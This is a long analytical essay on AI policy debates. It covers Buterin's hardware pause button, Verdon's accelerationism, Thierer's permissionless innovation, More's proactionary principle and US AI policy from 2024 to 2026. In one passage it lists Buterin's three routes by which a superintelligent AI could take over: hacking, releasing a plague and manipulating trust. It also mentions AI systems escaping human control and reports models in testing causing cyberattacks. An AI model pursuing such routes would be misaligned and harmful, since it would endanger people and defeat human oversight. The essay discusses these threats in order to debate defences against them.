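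The pause button also has practical problems. Chips already in data centres lack the lock, and even if the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip had a lock from today, the old ones would still make up a tenth of the total after 3.3 years and a hundredth after 6.6. Anyone who expects superintelligence in five years would have to start installing locks almost at once. And because the chips need all three signatures, any one of the bodies could stop the world's AI by refusing to sign. This makes a pause easy to impose when it is needed, but it could also let a government that controlled one of the bodies, or a hacker who disabled one, extort the whole industry.

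Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that a critic told Buterin the plan was naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult. That is true, but it doesn't show that this proposal is feasible. He proposes limiting everyone equally instead of a race in which America forces its terms on China. Equal limits would require the cooperation that he says is becoming rarer.

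A pause would also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. On Barnett's reasoning, if AI would prevent half of all deaths, a two-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.73 percentage points to save more living people than would die because of it. Buterin would start a pause only after a serious warning, when the risk would probably look much larger than that.

He calls both liability and the pause button "temporary stopgaps". He estimates that a laptop will be able to do what today's supercomputers can do in about five years. The pause would therefore be worthwhile only if people used the time to build better defences.

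### Can defence keep up?

Buterin admits that many technologies help attackers as well as defenders, and gives the example of nuclear physics, which led to both bombs and power stations. He argues that the distinction is still useful, just as freedom is a useful idea even though people disagree about whether taxes reduce it. He is also wary of weapons that people describe as defensive. American technology was helping Ukraine resist an invasion when he wrote, but he thinks anyone who supports military technology in general is betting that the strongest power will always be on the right side.

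His reply works for air filters but less well for AI. A program that finds security flaws in software can help a company fix them or a criminal exploit them. Who gains more depends largely on who gets the program first. A developer could favour defence by giving the people who maintain important software a few months' head start. But the developer would then be choosing whom to trust with a powerful tool, and Buterin wants technology to spread power as well as protect people. These two aims conflict here, however technologies are classified.

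Defence might also fail against an AI far more capable than the people it attacked. Buterin lists three ways such an AI could take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. The defences he proposes against each would make a takeover harder, and an attack that needed all three routes could fail at any of them. But his list includes only attacks that people have thought of. It also leaves out the gradual loss of human influence, which could happen without an attack.

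Buterin doesn't think defence alone will keep people in charge. Even in Iain Banks's much-loved *Culture* novels about superintelligence, he finds that humans are little more than the machines' pets. He therefore hopes people will merge with AI. They would begin with programs that work alongside them, such as an image editor in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. Later they would connect their brains to computers, which could cut the delay between a thought and the machine's response from seconds to milliseconds. Eventually they might run their minds entirely on computers.

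One of Buterin's own arguments also applies to this plan. He thinks the arrangement in *Star Trek*, where people give orders to intelligent computers, could not last, because civilisations that let the machines decide would outperform the others. A machine that had to consult a human brain would have the same disadvantage, at least until the brain ran on a computer too. His merger would therefore need either a long pause or an agreement not to build machines that act alone. Sutton's premises allow two futures, and Buterin's merger is the one in which people augment themselves.

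### Buterin and Verdon on concentrated power

In March 2026 Buterin debated Verdon on a podcast from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. According to the notes to *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), Eddy Lazzarin of a16z crypto and Shaw Walters, founder of the AI company Eliza Labs, joined them. They spent more than 20 of the 98 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation, 18 on open-source software, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines, and only about eight on whether to slow AI down.

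Concentrated power was central to the debate. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that relayed a report by the news service ChainCatcher, Buterin argued for defensive, decentralised infrastructure to safeguard civilisation. Verdon answered that broad technological acceleration is the best way to counter monopoly.

Many accelerationists share Verdon's fear that one company or country will dominate the rest. They argue that rules make AI more expensive to build and give officials a say in who may build it, so fewer groups have it. They think it is safer to let everyone develop AI quickly and openly, so that many rivals keep one another in check.

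The argument identifies a real danger in licences and state monopolies, but it conflates how fast AI develops with how widely it is shared. A company that builds a $50 billion data centre to get ahead of its rivals accelerates AI while concentrating it, because almost nobody else can afford one. A law requiring developers to publish their models might slow investment and still spread power, so an accelerationist who mainly fears monopoly should sometimes prefer the law.

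Buterin shares the fear of concentrated power. He complains that many plans to save the world give a small group extreme power and hope that it will behave well, and he points to the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. But he doubts that rivalry would keep power balanced among AI developers. Ethereum runs on several independent programs that do the same job, so that a fault in one won't bring down the network. One of them, Prysm, once had more than 70 per cent of the network, and its share fell below 45 per cent only after the community deliberately worked to reduce it.

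Competing AIs would be harder to keep in balance if AI helped to improve itself. If one laboratory starts six months before another and both double their AI's ability every year, the leader's AI stays about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If instead the first doubling takes 12 months, the next six, the next three, and so on, the leader's AI is twice as capable as its rival's 18 months after the leader starts and nearly five times as capable after 22.5 months, although the leader is still six months ahead. Verdon's remedy therefore depends on progress staying fairly steady, or on laboratories sharing what they learn before one gains a decisive lead.

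Buterin has another objection to acceleration that is decentralised but not defensive. He argues in *d/acc* that where attack is easy, people live under a constant threat of catastrophe until somebody offers to protect them and never gives up power. If he is right, spreading dangerous technology widely could lead to the central control that Verdon wants to avoid.

Verdon's warning about world government also applies to the pause button. Buterin had made a similar point in the interview with Wiblin, months before he proposed the button. He added that whoever gained control of such a mechanism might use it against other technologies, including the human enhancement he supports. His later design partly answers this objection, because nobody could use it to pause a single rival and it would not affect personal computers.

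Their published positions agree on open-source technology and on the danger of a monopoly. They differ on whether people can build a brake on AI that nobody will misuse, and whether going without one is riskier. Buterin has kept seeking protections that don't need such a brake. In the May 2026 interview *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, he discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom. Air filters and secure software fit that description, but someone would still have to control a lock on the world's AI chips.

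## Adam Thierer and the case for permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy scholar, is a leading defender of permissionless innovation. He would leave AI developers mostly alone until somebody shows that they are doing serious harm, whereas Buterin would give international bodies a switch for the world's AI chips, to use after a serious warning. Thierer wants people to be free to try things because he thinks that makes them richer and healthier, and he makes no claims about entropy or settling space.

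Thierer gave his fullest account in *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016), which deals mainly with the internet, drones, driverless cars and medical devices. He wrote it at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He now works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, where he applies the same ideas to AI.

### Who has to prove what

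Thierer starts from what he calls the "permission question", whether inventors need officials' approval before they release something new. Under permissionless innovation, they can release it without approval unless someone makes "a compelling case" that it will do serious harm, and people deal with other problems as they appear. Under the precautionary principle, as Thierer defines it, officials restrict an invention until its developers prove that it won't harm anyone or upset existing laws, norms and traditions.

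Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle lead to different decisions when nobody knows whether a product is safe. Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels by drone, and there is no data on how often drones fall on people. Under permissionless innovation, the company can start flying, and the first injuries lead to lawsuits or a new rule. Under the precautionary principle, it can't fly until it has evidence of safety, which may be hard to collect without flying. When the evidence is clear, both approaches lead to the same decision, such as banning a toy that poisons children or allowing one that is harmless.

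Thierer's version of the precautionary principle is easy to criticize, because no inventor can prove that a product will never harm anyone. Governments usually adopt milder versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed only that when serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures. Someone could accept that and still allow nearly all inventions.

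Thierer also allows exceptions to permissionless innovation. He accepts precaution when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he doesn't object to government restrictions on uranium and bazookas. In other cases, he wants regulators to compare a rule's costs and benefits and try education or voluntary standards before imposing it.

### Four arguments against acting early

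In 1982 a handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that it was illegal to use ARPAnet, the government network from which the internet grew, for commercial profit. Thierer thinks the people behind this ban meant well but couldn't imagine what businesses would do with an open network. Regulators of any new technology have the same problem, because they must make rules for uses that nobody has thought of yet. He also borrows from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued long before Barnett that people find out what is dangerous by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so a rule that forbids mistakes also stops people from learning. As Thierer says in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, planes, trains and cars were all "pretty damn risky" at first, and a strict precautionary principle would have banned them.

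Rules can also produce knowledge, however, as when Frances Kelsey demanded safety data on thalidomide. Rules requiring tests of AI models would likewise give regulators, and often the developers themselves, new information.

Thierer's second argument is that rules protect established companies. In his book, he cites taxi commissions that tried to keep out Uber and Lyft. Fixed costs can have a similar effect unintentionally. If a licence costs $5 million, a company with 1,000 hospital customers pays $5,000 per customer, while a start-up with ten customers pays $500,000. Andreessen made a similar argument with his Baptists and bootleggers. In R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicts that a growing patchwork of state laws will burden smaller companies that build AI applications, and he fears for open-source AI. The argument is weaker for the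 most advanced models, because the cost of computing already keeps nearly everyone out.

The benefits that a rule prevents are also hard to see. The nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat urged people to consider the unseen effects of a policy as well as the seen ones, and Thierer applies this to America's drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He quotes the investor Tim Chang, who had never backed a company that needed FDA approval and said he would "scream in fear and run away" if he saw the requirement in a business plan. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin called health "a painful business to be in" for similar reasons. The devices that such investors might have funded are among the unseen losses.

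But the harm that a rule prevents is just as invisible. Americans know what Kelsey spared them only because other countries sold thalidomide. Unseen benefits are a reason to look harder for evidence on both sides, but they may not always outweigh the unseen harms.

Thierer's last argument is that existing law can correct most harm after it happens. If an AI program misreads a scan, the patient can sue the hospital or the developer. If a company lies about what its AI can do, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act against it. In his 2025 House subcommittee testimony on *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer argued that laws on discrimination and data security already apply to AI. Such laws also give companies a financial reason to be careful.

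For this to work, victims have to know that someone harmed them and be able to prove it, and the company has to be able to pay. A patient may never learn that a program delayed her diagnosis. If she does, a court may have trouble deciding whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor was at fault. These problems arise even with ordinary harms, and a disaster could cause more damage than any company could pay for.

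### The internet of the 1990s

Thierer's favourite precedent is American internet policy under President Bill Clinton. The government opened the network to business in the early 1990s, and in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 Congress avoided regulating it like telephones or broadcasting. Section 230, a provision of that act, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 1997 the administration declared in a framework for electronic commerce that "the private sector should lead". The next year, Congress blocked discriminatory taxes on the internet. Both parties supported this approach, and in March 2024 Thierer urged Congress to follow it for AI.

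Anyone could start an online shop, a search engine or an encyclopedia without asking an official, and American companies came to lead the industry. Thierer contrasts this with Europe, where governments regulated more and fewer large internet companies emerged. Regulation probably explains part of the difference, but American start-ups also had more investors and a huge market with one main language. The precedent also includes government spending, since the Defense Department had paid for ARPAnet.

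Thierer offers lawsuits as one of the remedies that can substitute for regulation, yet he thinks today's internet would probably not exist without Section 230, which worked by taking that remedy away. If lawmakers gave AI companies similar immunity, people harmed by an AI system might have no regulator to turn to and no way to sue.

Light regulation also did not stop a handful of companies from coming to dominate search, social media and online shopping. Thierer wrote in 2016 that the alleged harms of commercial data collection were "almost never substantiated". Two years later, journalists revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The Federal Trade Commission used existing law to fine Facebook $5 billion in 2019, but only after the data had spread.

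Most uses of AI closely resemble the early internet. A homework tutor or a program that drafts contracts may do some damage, but people can notice and repair it, and officials are unlikely to predict which products will turn out well. The most advanced models are different because only a few companies can afford to build them and the models can act on their own, which web pages in 1997 could not do. A policy could follow the Clinton approach for applications and still require more of the companies that build the most advanced models.

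### A licence for AI medical tools

Suppose a government is considering whether to require a licence for every AI program that diagnoses disease, and a licence takes a year to get. Ten new programs appear each year. Eight work well, and each would save 50 lives if doctors could use it during the year it spends waiting. The other two are faulty, and each would kill 150 patients before doctors noticed and stopped using it. If licensing officials catch both faulty programs, the rule prevents 300 deaths, but 400 people die whom the working programs would have saved.

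A deregulationist who weighs costs and benefits would oppose this rule. An e/acc thinker who values speed as such would also oppose it, because it slows AI down. The table shows how each would respond if the facts were different.

| Version of the rule | Effect of the licence on when patients get good programs | Lives saved by catching faulty programs | Verdict on costs and benefits | Verdict on speed as such |
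|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year review | 400 lives lost | 300 | Oppose | Oppose |
| One-year review, but each faulty program would kill 400 people because doctors rarely notice the errors | 400 lives lost | 800 | Support | Oppose |
| Three-month review | 100 lives lost | 300 | Support | Oppose |
| One-year review, but hospitals would otherwise wait two years before trusting a new program | 400 lives saved | 300 | Support | Support |

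In the last row, the licence brings the good programs into use a year earlier, so even someone who cares only about speed has a reason to want it.

A real deregulationist would also ask whether the officials would catch the faulty programs and whether the agency would keep widening its powers. Discussing health care on the podcast DC EKG (2026), Thierer worried less about a single licence than about the more than a thousand state bills on AI, some of which would affect mental health chatbots. A developer might face a different rule in every state, which would multiply the costs in the table without catching many more faults.

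Verdon, the best-known e/acc thinker, would probably deny that the faulty programs would last long. In his 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that "the market will exhibit caution" because nobody puts money into things that harm them. He also compared AI to wolves that people turned into dogs, arguing that the systems that survive will be the ones people find useful. When Fridman objected that buyers don't always have good information, Verdon answered that this is why people need freedom of speech and information. In the table's second row, though, hospitals would keep buying the faulty programs because nobody had told them about the errors, so Verdon's answer would support a duty to publish test results.

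Verdon measures progress by the energy that a civilisation captures. A medical program matters very little by this measure, because saving elderly patients hardly changes the total. Someone who applied the measure strictly would care much more about delays to a power station.

E/acc thinkers and deregulationists can also disagree about rules that speed up AI. Suppose the government made every hospital hand its patients' scans to AI developers. The e/acc thinker would have a reason to approve, because the programs would improve faster. The deregulationist would ask what the rule would cost hospitals and how it would affect patients' privacy, and would probably dislike the compulsion.

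### How far deregulationists differ among themselves

Some deregulationists oppose government help for AI as much as government restrictions on it. In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance praised the White House's plan but regretted its offer of grants and tax incentives to small businesses that adopt AI. The group thinks AI will succeed without encouragement from Washington.

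Others accept some rules for the largest developers. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who attacked the "silent consensus" on AI succession, was a prominent critic of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have held large AI companies liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Its successor, SB 53, focuses on transparency instead. Ball called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices", according to TechCrunch's interview with the bill's sponsor, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*.

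Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains what SB 53 requires. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and results on tests for catastrophic risk. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, and give employees a confidential way to raise safety concerns. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

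Nobody needs permission to release a model under these rules, so Ball's support for them is consistent with most of Thierer's arguments. Disclosure also helps with two problems Thierer raises, because it gives more information to regulators who know too little and lets someone who sues a developer find out what it knew about the danger. *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025) asks Congress for a "learning period" before new AI-specific rules. Lawmakers would learn more during such a period if developers had to share their test results with them.

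The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is nevertheless a strange victory for people who prefer courts to regulators, because California dropped the liability provisions but kept the paperwork requirements. SB 1047 also required safety measures in advance, so its free-market critics had other reasons to oppose it, but those who say the courts will deal with harm should be willing to let them do so.

### Max More's proactionary principle

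Two decades before effective accelerationism, the philosopher Max More tried to write a rule for decisions about new technology that would favour progress without ignoring danger. As a transhumanist, he wanted people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. His first draft, *The Proactionary Principle*, grew out of a 2004 online summit of the Extropy Institute, an organisation for technological optimists. Keynote participants included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. In a revised version, More (2005) offered the principle as a "replacement for the widely-used precautionary principle".

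In the short statement reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle*, More begins by calling people's freedom to innovate "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". He says that anyone proposing a restriction should judge risks by the available science rather than popular opinion, account for the opportunities that would be lost, and keep the restriction in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm.

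More added detailed instructions, including to deal with "known and proven threats" before hypothetical ones and to treat technological risks on the same basis as natural risks (quoted in Econlib, 2007). For example, an untested vaccine may be dangerous, but so is the disease. On his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly similarly argued that doing nothing has downsides too, some of which become visible only after a long time. More also recommended setting a date to review each decision, since conditions might change.

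Thierer could accept nearly all of this as policy. More was willing to accept regulators too. In a 2006 article, he wrote that agencies should use his principle if they had to be involved, and he suggested industry standards and public report cards as alternatives. But he arrived at the principle from a belief that innovation is critical to humanity's future, not from studying regulation. That brings him closer to the accelerationists than an economist who compares a new drug and a new road as two projects. In *Knowing and acting* (2013), Holbrook and Briggle treat the precautionary and proactionary principles as rival tools for officials who must decide before they know enough, for example when one group wants to go ahead with a project and another fears for its water.

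More's principle gives unclear guidance on extreme risks. Another version of *The Proactionary Principle* ranks immediate threats above distant ones, more certain threats above less certain ones, and irreversible effects above passing ones. Human extinction through AI would be irreversible, but it is also uncertain, and many people consider it distant. More also wants decision makers to choose the measure with the highest expected value. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths, which would outweigh many proven threats, yet More says to deal with proven threats first.

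Even so, evidence could persuade a follower of More to restrict a technology. Verdon rejects this kind of calculation. He told Fridman that the world is too chaotic for anyone to estimate the probability of doom, and that people's fears bias them towards frightening futures. But if the future is that unpredictable, he has no better basis for predicting the enormous benefits he says people would lose by slowing down. He replies that physics favours growth, but this argument has all the problems of his theory.

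### Verdon's "Second Amendment for AI"

Verdon wants people to have a right to AI similar to the right to keep and bear arms in the American constitution's Second Amendment, which many supporters value as a defence against tyranny. He discussed the idea in December 2024 on *Guillaume Verdon*, a podcast from the libertarian magazine Reason. The programme presented his company as an attempt to make AGI arrive quickly and keep it out of the control of any single company or government.

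A year earlier, he had told Fridman that safety was "the perfect cover for centralization of power". He said no amount of control would be enough, because an official who had made the world 99.99 per cent safe could always ask for more surveillance to make it 99.999 per cent safe.

Thierer's case for open-source AI depends on evidence, so he would have to allow an exception if someone showed that a particular model would probably cause a disaster. Verdon tries to exempt AI from the cost-benefit analysis that Thierer recommends by asking for a right. A right is meant to hold regardless of such analysis. People keep their freedom of speech, for example, even when a speech does more harm than good.

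Others have borrowed the same language. Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen's firm, called for a "right to bear technology" (Boyle, 2025). *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, from the gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense, goes further than most accelerationists by allowing that someone can consider AI dangerous and still reject regulation.

The Second Amendment lets Americans own rifles but doesn't entitle them to nuclear weapons, and Thierer himself accepts restrictions on bazookas. A right to AI would have limits too, so courts would have to decide which models are too dangerous for it to cover, and they would need evidence of danger to do so. The right would also do less against monopoly than Verdon hopes, because a citizen with a constitutional right to computing power still couldn't afford a data centre.

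### Harm that nobody can correct

All of Thierer's arguments assume that people can still learn from a mistake after making it. Like Verdon's case for variety, his arguments fail if the mistake kills everyone or lets an AI system permanently escape human control.

Thierer makes exceptions for irreversible catastrophes, but only if the harm is also highly probable and immediate. A 2 per cent chance of AI killing everyone would be far from highly probable, yet it would amount to 164 million expected deaths, and nearly any cost-benefit analysis would justify substantial precaution. Requiring the threat to be immediate is also a problem, because a legislature may need years to pass and enforce a law. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, therefore wants governments to act before "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*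 (Miotti, 2026).

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, describe how AI companies' badly designed experiments in the summer of 2026 led to cyberattacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and on firms such as Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. They conclude that governments must regulate how companies develop and test AI, since the models involved had not yet been released and rules about products on the market would have come too late. In 2024, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about AI than Ball is, had proposed a milder remedy. They wanted companies to tell the public when a model still in development reached a major new capability.

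Deregulationists mostly reply that the evidence for a catastrophe is weak. In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (2026), Huddleston, a scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that people have found better ways to balance risks than shutting down innovation. Thierer points to earlier alarms that proved false. In the R Street Institute's *AI and the jobs apocalypse that wasn't*, he collects headlines announcing the end of work, including one from The Atlantic in 2015.

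The summer's incidents can support either side. The damage was limited and the companies are investigating, which is roughly how trial and error should work. But the experiments showed that models can cause harm outside the laboratory before anyone decides to release them. Past false alarms are useful evidence about how easily people panic, but weak evidence about systems that didn't exist at the time.

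In his book, Thierer calls many warnings "technopanics" and attributes them to nostalgia, elitism, the media's preference for bad news, and interest groups that profit from fear. He calls the result "Chicken Little–ism". This explanation fits some moral panics about video games and social networks, but it fits AI safety advocates poorly, since most of them like technology and quite a few build it. Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* presents research by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, who complain that some American and British policymakers treat precaution as little better than Luddism, the machine-breaking of nineteenth-century textile workers. Thierer is milder than Andreessen and says defenders of innovation must address critics' hard questions.

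The deregulationists' better reply is that precaution can also do irreversible harm. Thierer quotes the law professor Frank Cross, who wrote that there is no "risk-free lunch" because efforts to remove one risk create others. A government that could stop all dangerous AI would have to watch a great many computers, and it might not give up that power. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman write in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that the bill includes prison sentences of up to 20 years, a pause of unstated length, and a new cabinet department to monitor AI. They also suspect that Sanders mainly wants control, because he earlier proposed to fund public programmes from AI companies' profits, which a pause would shrink.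 But Sanders may simply want the public to share in whatever AI companies are allowed to build.

Deregulationists also object to state power when it affects companies they disagree with. During the June 2026 dispute over the takedown of an Anthropic model, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another pro-technology think tank, objected to the "escalation of government intervention", although they disagree with Anthropic about regulation. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) records their protest. Patel, who is not a deregulationist, made a related argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that a state which ruins a company for refusing to serve it on terms the company finds immoral is copying the worst parts of China's system.

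Like Verdon's warning about tyranny, this reply is much stronger against a ban than against a duty to publish test results. Even without AI laws, officials can pressure a company through government contracts and security powers, and they face fewer questions about fairness when no statute sets out what the company was supposed to do.

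## United States AI policy from 2024 to 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration used contracts and security powers to restrict AI companies, after spending its first year removing rules on them. Until then, accelerationists and deregulationists had mostly been allies, fighting a California safety bill together and then trying to stop states from regulating AI. They agreed less once the government began to pay for AI and decide who could use it.

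### The coalition against SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill applied to developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

Andreessen's firm and free-market critics such as Dean Ball campaigned against the bill. OpenAI warned that it might slow progress and said it preferred federal rules. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, eight Democratic members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that they were "very concerned" about the "innovation economy of California". The Democrats were defending an industry in their home state, which they could do without holding any theory about intelligence.

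The bill's supporters were just as mixed. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building AI, said California should probably pass it. Anthropic asked for changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company said it was not certain of this.

The AI Now Institute accuses the industry of bad faith. It points out that Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and that fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against a modest state safety bill. The contrast is embarrassing, but a company can want a federal law and still oppose a state one. Semafor reports that OpenAI later supported a federal order on testing AI models, so its stated preference for federal rules was probably more than an excuse.

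Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Accelerationists welcomed the veto, but probably not his argument about smaller models, which supports a broader law. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the transparency law that Ball praised.

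Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had meanwhile endorsed Donald Trump for president. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes the July 2024 podcast in which they explained why. They read out a promise from Trump's platform to repeal President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Horowitz compared early regulation to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that goes 500 miles an hour. Like Thierer, he thought the government should regulate problems when they appeared.

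Horowitz recalled that Trump had a different reason, which was that a Chinese victory would be very bad for the world. "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win," Trump told them. A president who thinks this way may remove rules that slow American companies down, but he may also subsidise those companies, or seize control of what they make if it looks dangerous enough.

### Trying to stop the states

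Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That left regulation to the states, where legislators were introducing hundreds of AI bills. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed a Senate version that used federal broadband money to pressure states to comply. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

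AI safety advocates could not have produced such a result alone. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to losing the power to protect their residents, and senators from both parties worried about state laws on child safety and on AI imitations of musicians' voices. The moratorium also divided people who wanted fewer rules. Thierer thinks a patchwork of state laws costs too much, but a conservative who distrusts Washington may prefer a bad California law to a federal ban on state AI laws.

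Republicans tried again that autumn by proposing to add the ban to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out. *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, had promised to block the whole bill if it included the ban.

Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the attorney general to sue states whose AI laws went beyond a "minimally burdensome national policy framework" and threatened to withhold federal funds from them. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025), Newsom called the policy a "con". A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, so the order worked mainly as a threat. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's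 *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* notes that Trump set firm dates for action against state laws but no deadline for the national framework meant to replace them. He also put David Sacks, a venture capitalist with AI investments who was then the White House's "AI czar", in charge of developing the framework.

The White House published its National AI Legislative Framework in 2026 and asked Congress to turn it into a single federal standard. An industry source told The Daily Signal that Democrats had become more willing to negotiate once they heard that the White House might vet new AI models (*Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, 2026).

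A federal law that replaced state AI laws but delayed model releases would split the coalition against SB 1047. Suppose twenty states each pass a different reporting law that costs a developer $2 million a year. Congress offers to replace them all with one federal law that costs $10 million a year and makes the developer wait 30 days before each release. A deregulationist would weigh the saving of $30 million a year against the cost of the wait. An accelerationist might well prefer to keep the twenty state laws, because none of them delays a release.

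### Removing rules, speeding AI up and controlling it

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which Ball helped to write. Some of its more than 90 recommendations would remove rules, others would use public land, money and purchasing power to make AI arrive sooner, and a few would give officials more say over what AI does or who may have it. The table groups the administration's main measures in the same way.

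| Purpose | Measures | Likely view of a strict deregulationist | Likely view of an accelerationist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing rules | Repeal of Biden's order; shorter environmental reviews for data centres; lawsuits against state AI laws | Support, with doubts about overriding states | Support |
| Speeding AI up | Federal land for data centres; help with nuclear power and grid connections; military purchases; public research programmes | Oppose subsidies and favours to chosen companies | Support if AI arrives sooner |
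| Controlling AI | Political tests for AI that agencies buy; punishment of a supplier; export controls on AI models | Oppose without strong evidence of harm | Oppose most of it, but perhaps not controls aimed at rivals |

The administration seems to have made the most progress on measures that need an active government. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball estimates that after eleven months officials had done 30 to 40 per cent of what he wanted. He names nuclear energy, faster grid connections and the military's adoption of AI as the main successes. In November 2025 Trump also launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to build an AI platform for science using federal data and the national laboratories' computers.

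A strict deregulationist need not object to everything on that list. Letting a company connect a data centre to the grid in one year instead of five removes an obstacle, and the company can pay for the cables itself. But if the government leases land below its market price or gives tax breaks to businesses that buy AI, other people have to make up the difference. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance objected to the White House framework's grants for this reason. Public money also gives officials a reason to favour particular companies. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, so it now gains financially when Intel beats its competitors. Human Rights Watch (2025), which approaches the subject very differently, also criticised the administration's growing financial stake in the technology industry.

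The AI Now Institute traces government support for AI to the last months of the Biden administration, when the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for heavy investment in AI to keep ahead of China. The support therefore did not begin with Trump or with accelerationists. The institute argues that politicians now present industrial policy, meaning state help for a chosen industry, as the proper alternative to regulation. Someone can hold that view for purely military reasons, without wanting intelligence to spread through the universe.

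The measures for controlling AI are the hardest for either camp to accept. The Action Plan recommends that federal agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Somebody has to decide what counts as bias, and developers that want government contracts will try to guess the answer. A deregulationist would call this a speech rule enforced through purchasing, and an accelerationist would object that engineers will spend time on political balance instead of capability. Narrow security measures are easier to defend, since Thierer accepts restrictions on bazookas and few accelerationists want to help foreign hackers, but in 2026 such measures proved difficult to keep narrow.

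### Mythos and the signing that Trump cancelled

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of companies, so that they could repair their systems before criminals had anything similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about it.

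Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the White House changed course quickly. A year earlier, Vice President JD Vance had said in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". By early May 2026, officials were considering a formal role for the government in vetting all new models. Kevin Hassett, a Republican economist and the president's chief economic adviser, wanted companies to release models only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). His position is close to the form of the precautionary principle that Thierer criticises.

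Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May with technology executives present. The draft was much milder than Hassett's remark had suggested. It asked developers to voluntarily share their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all spoke to Trump in the hours before the ceremony, and he called it off. According to Semafor, they succeeded partly because they could appeal to an "accelerationist crowd" inside the White House, which included staff in Vance's office and in Hassett's own council.

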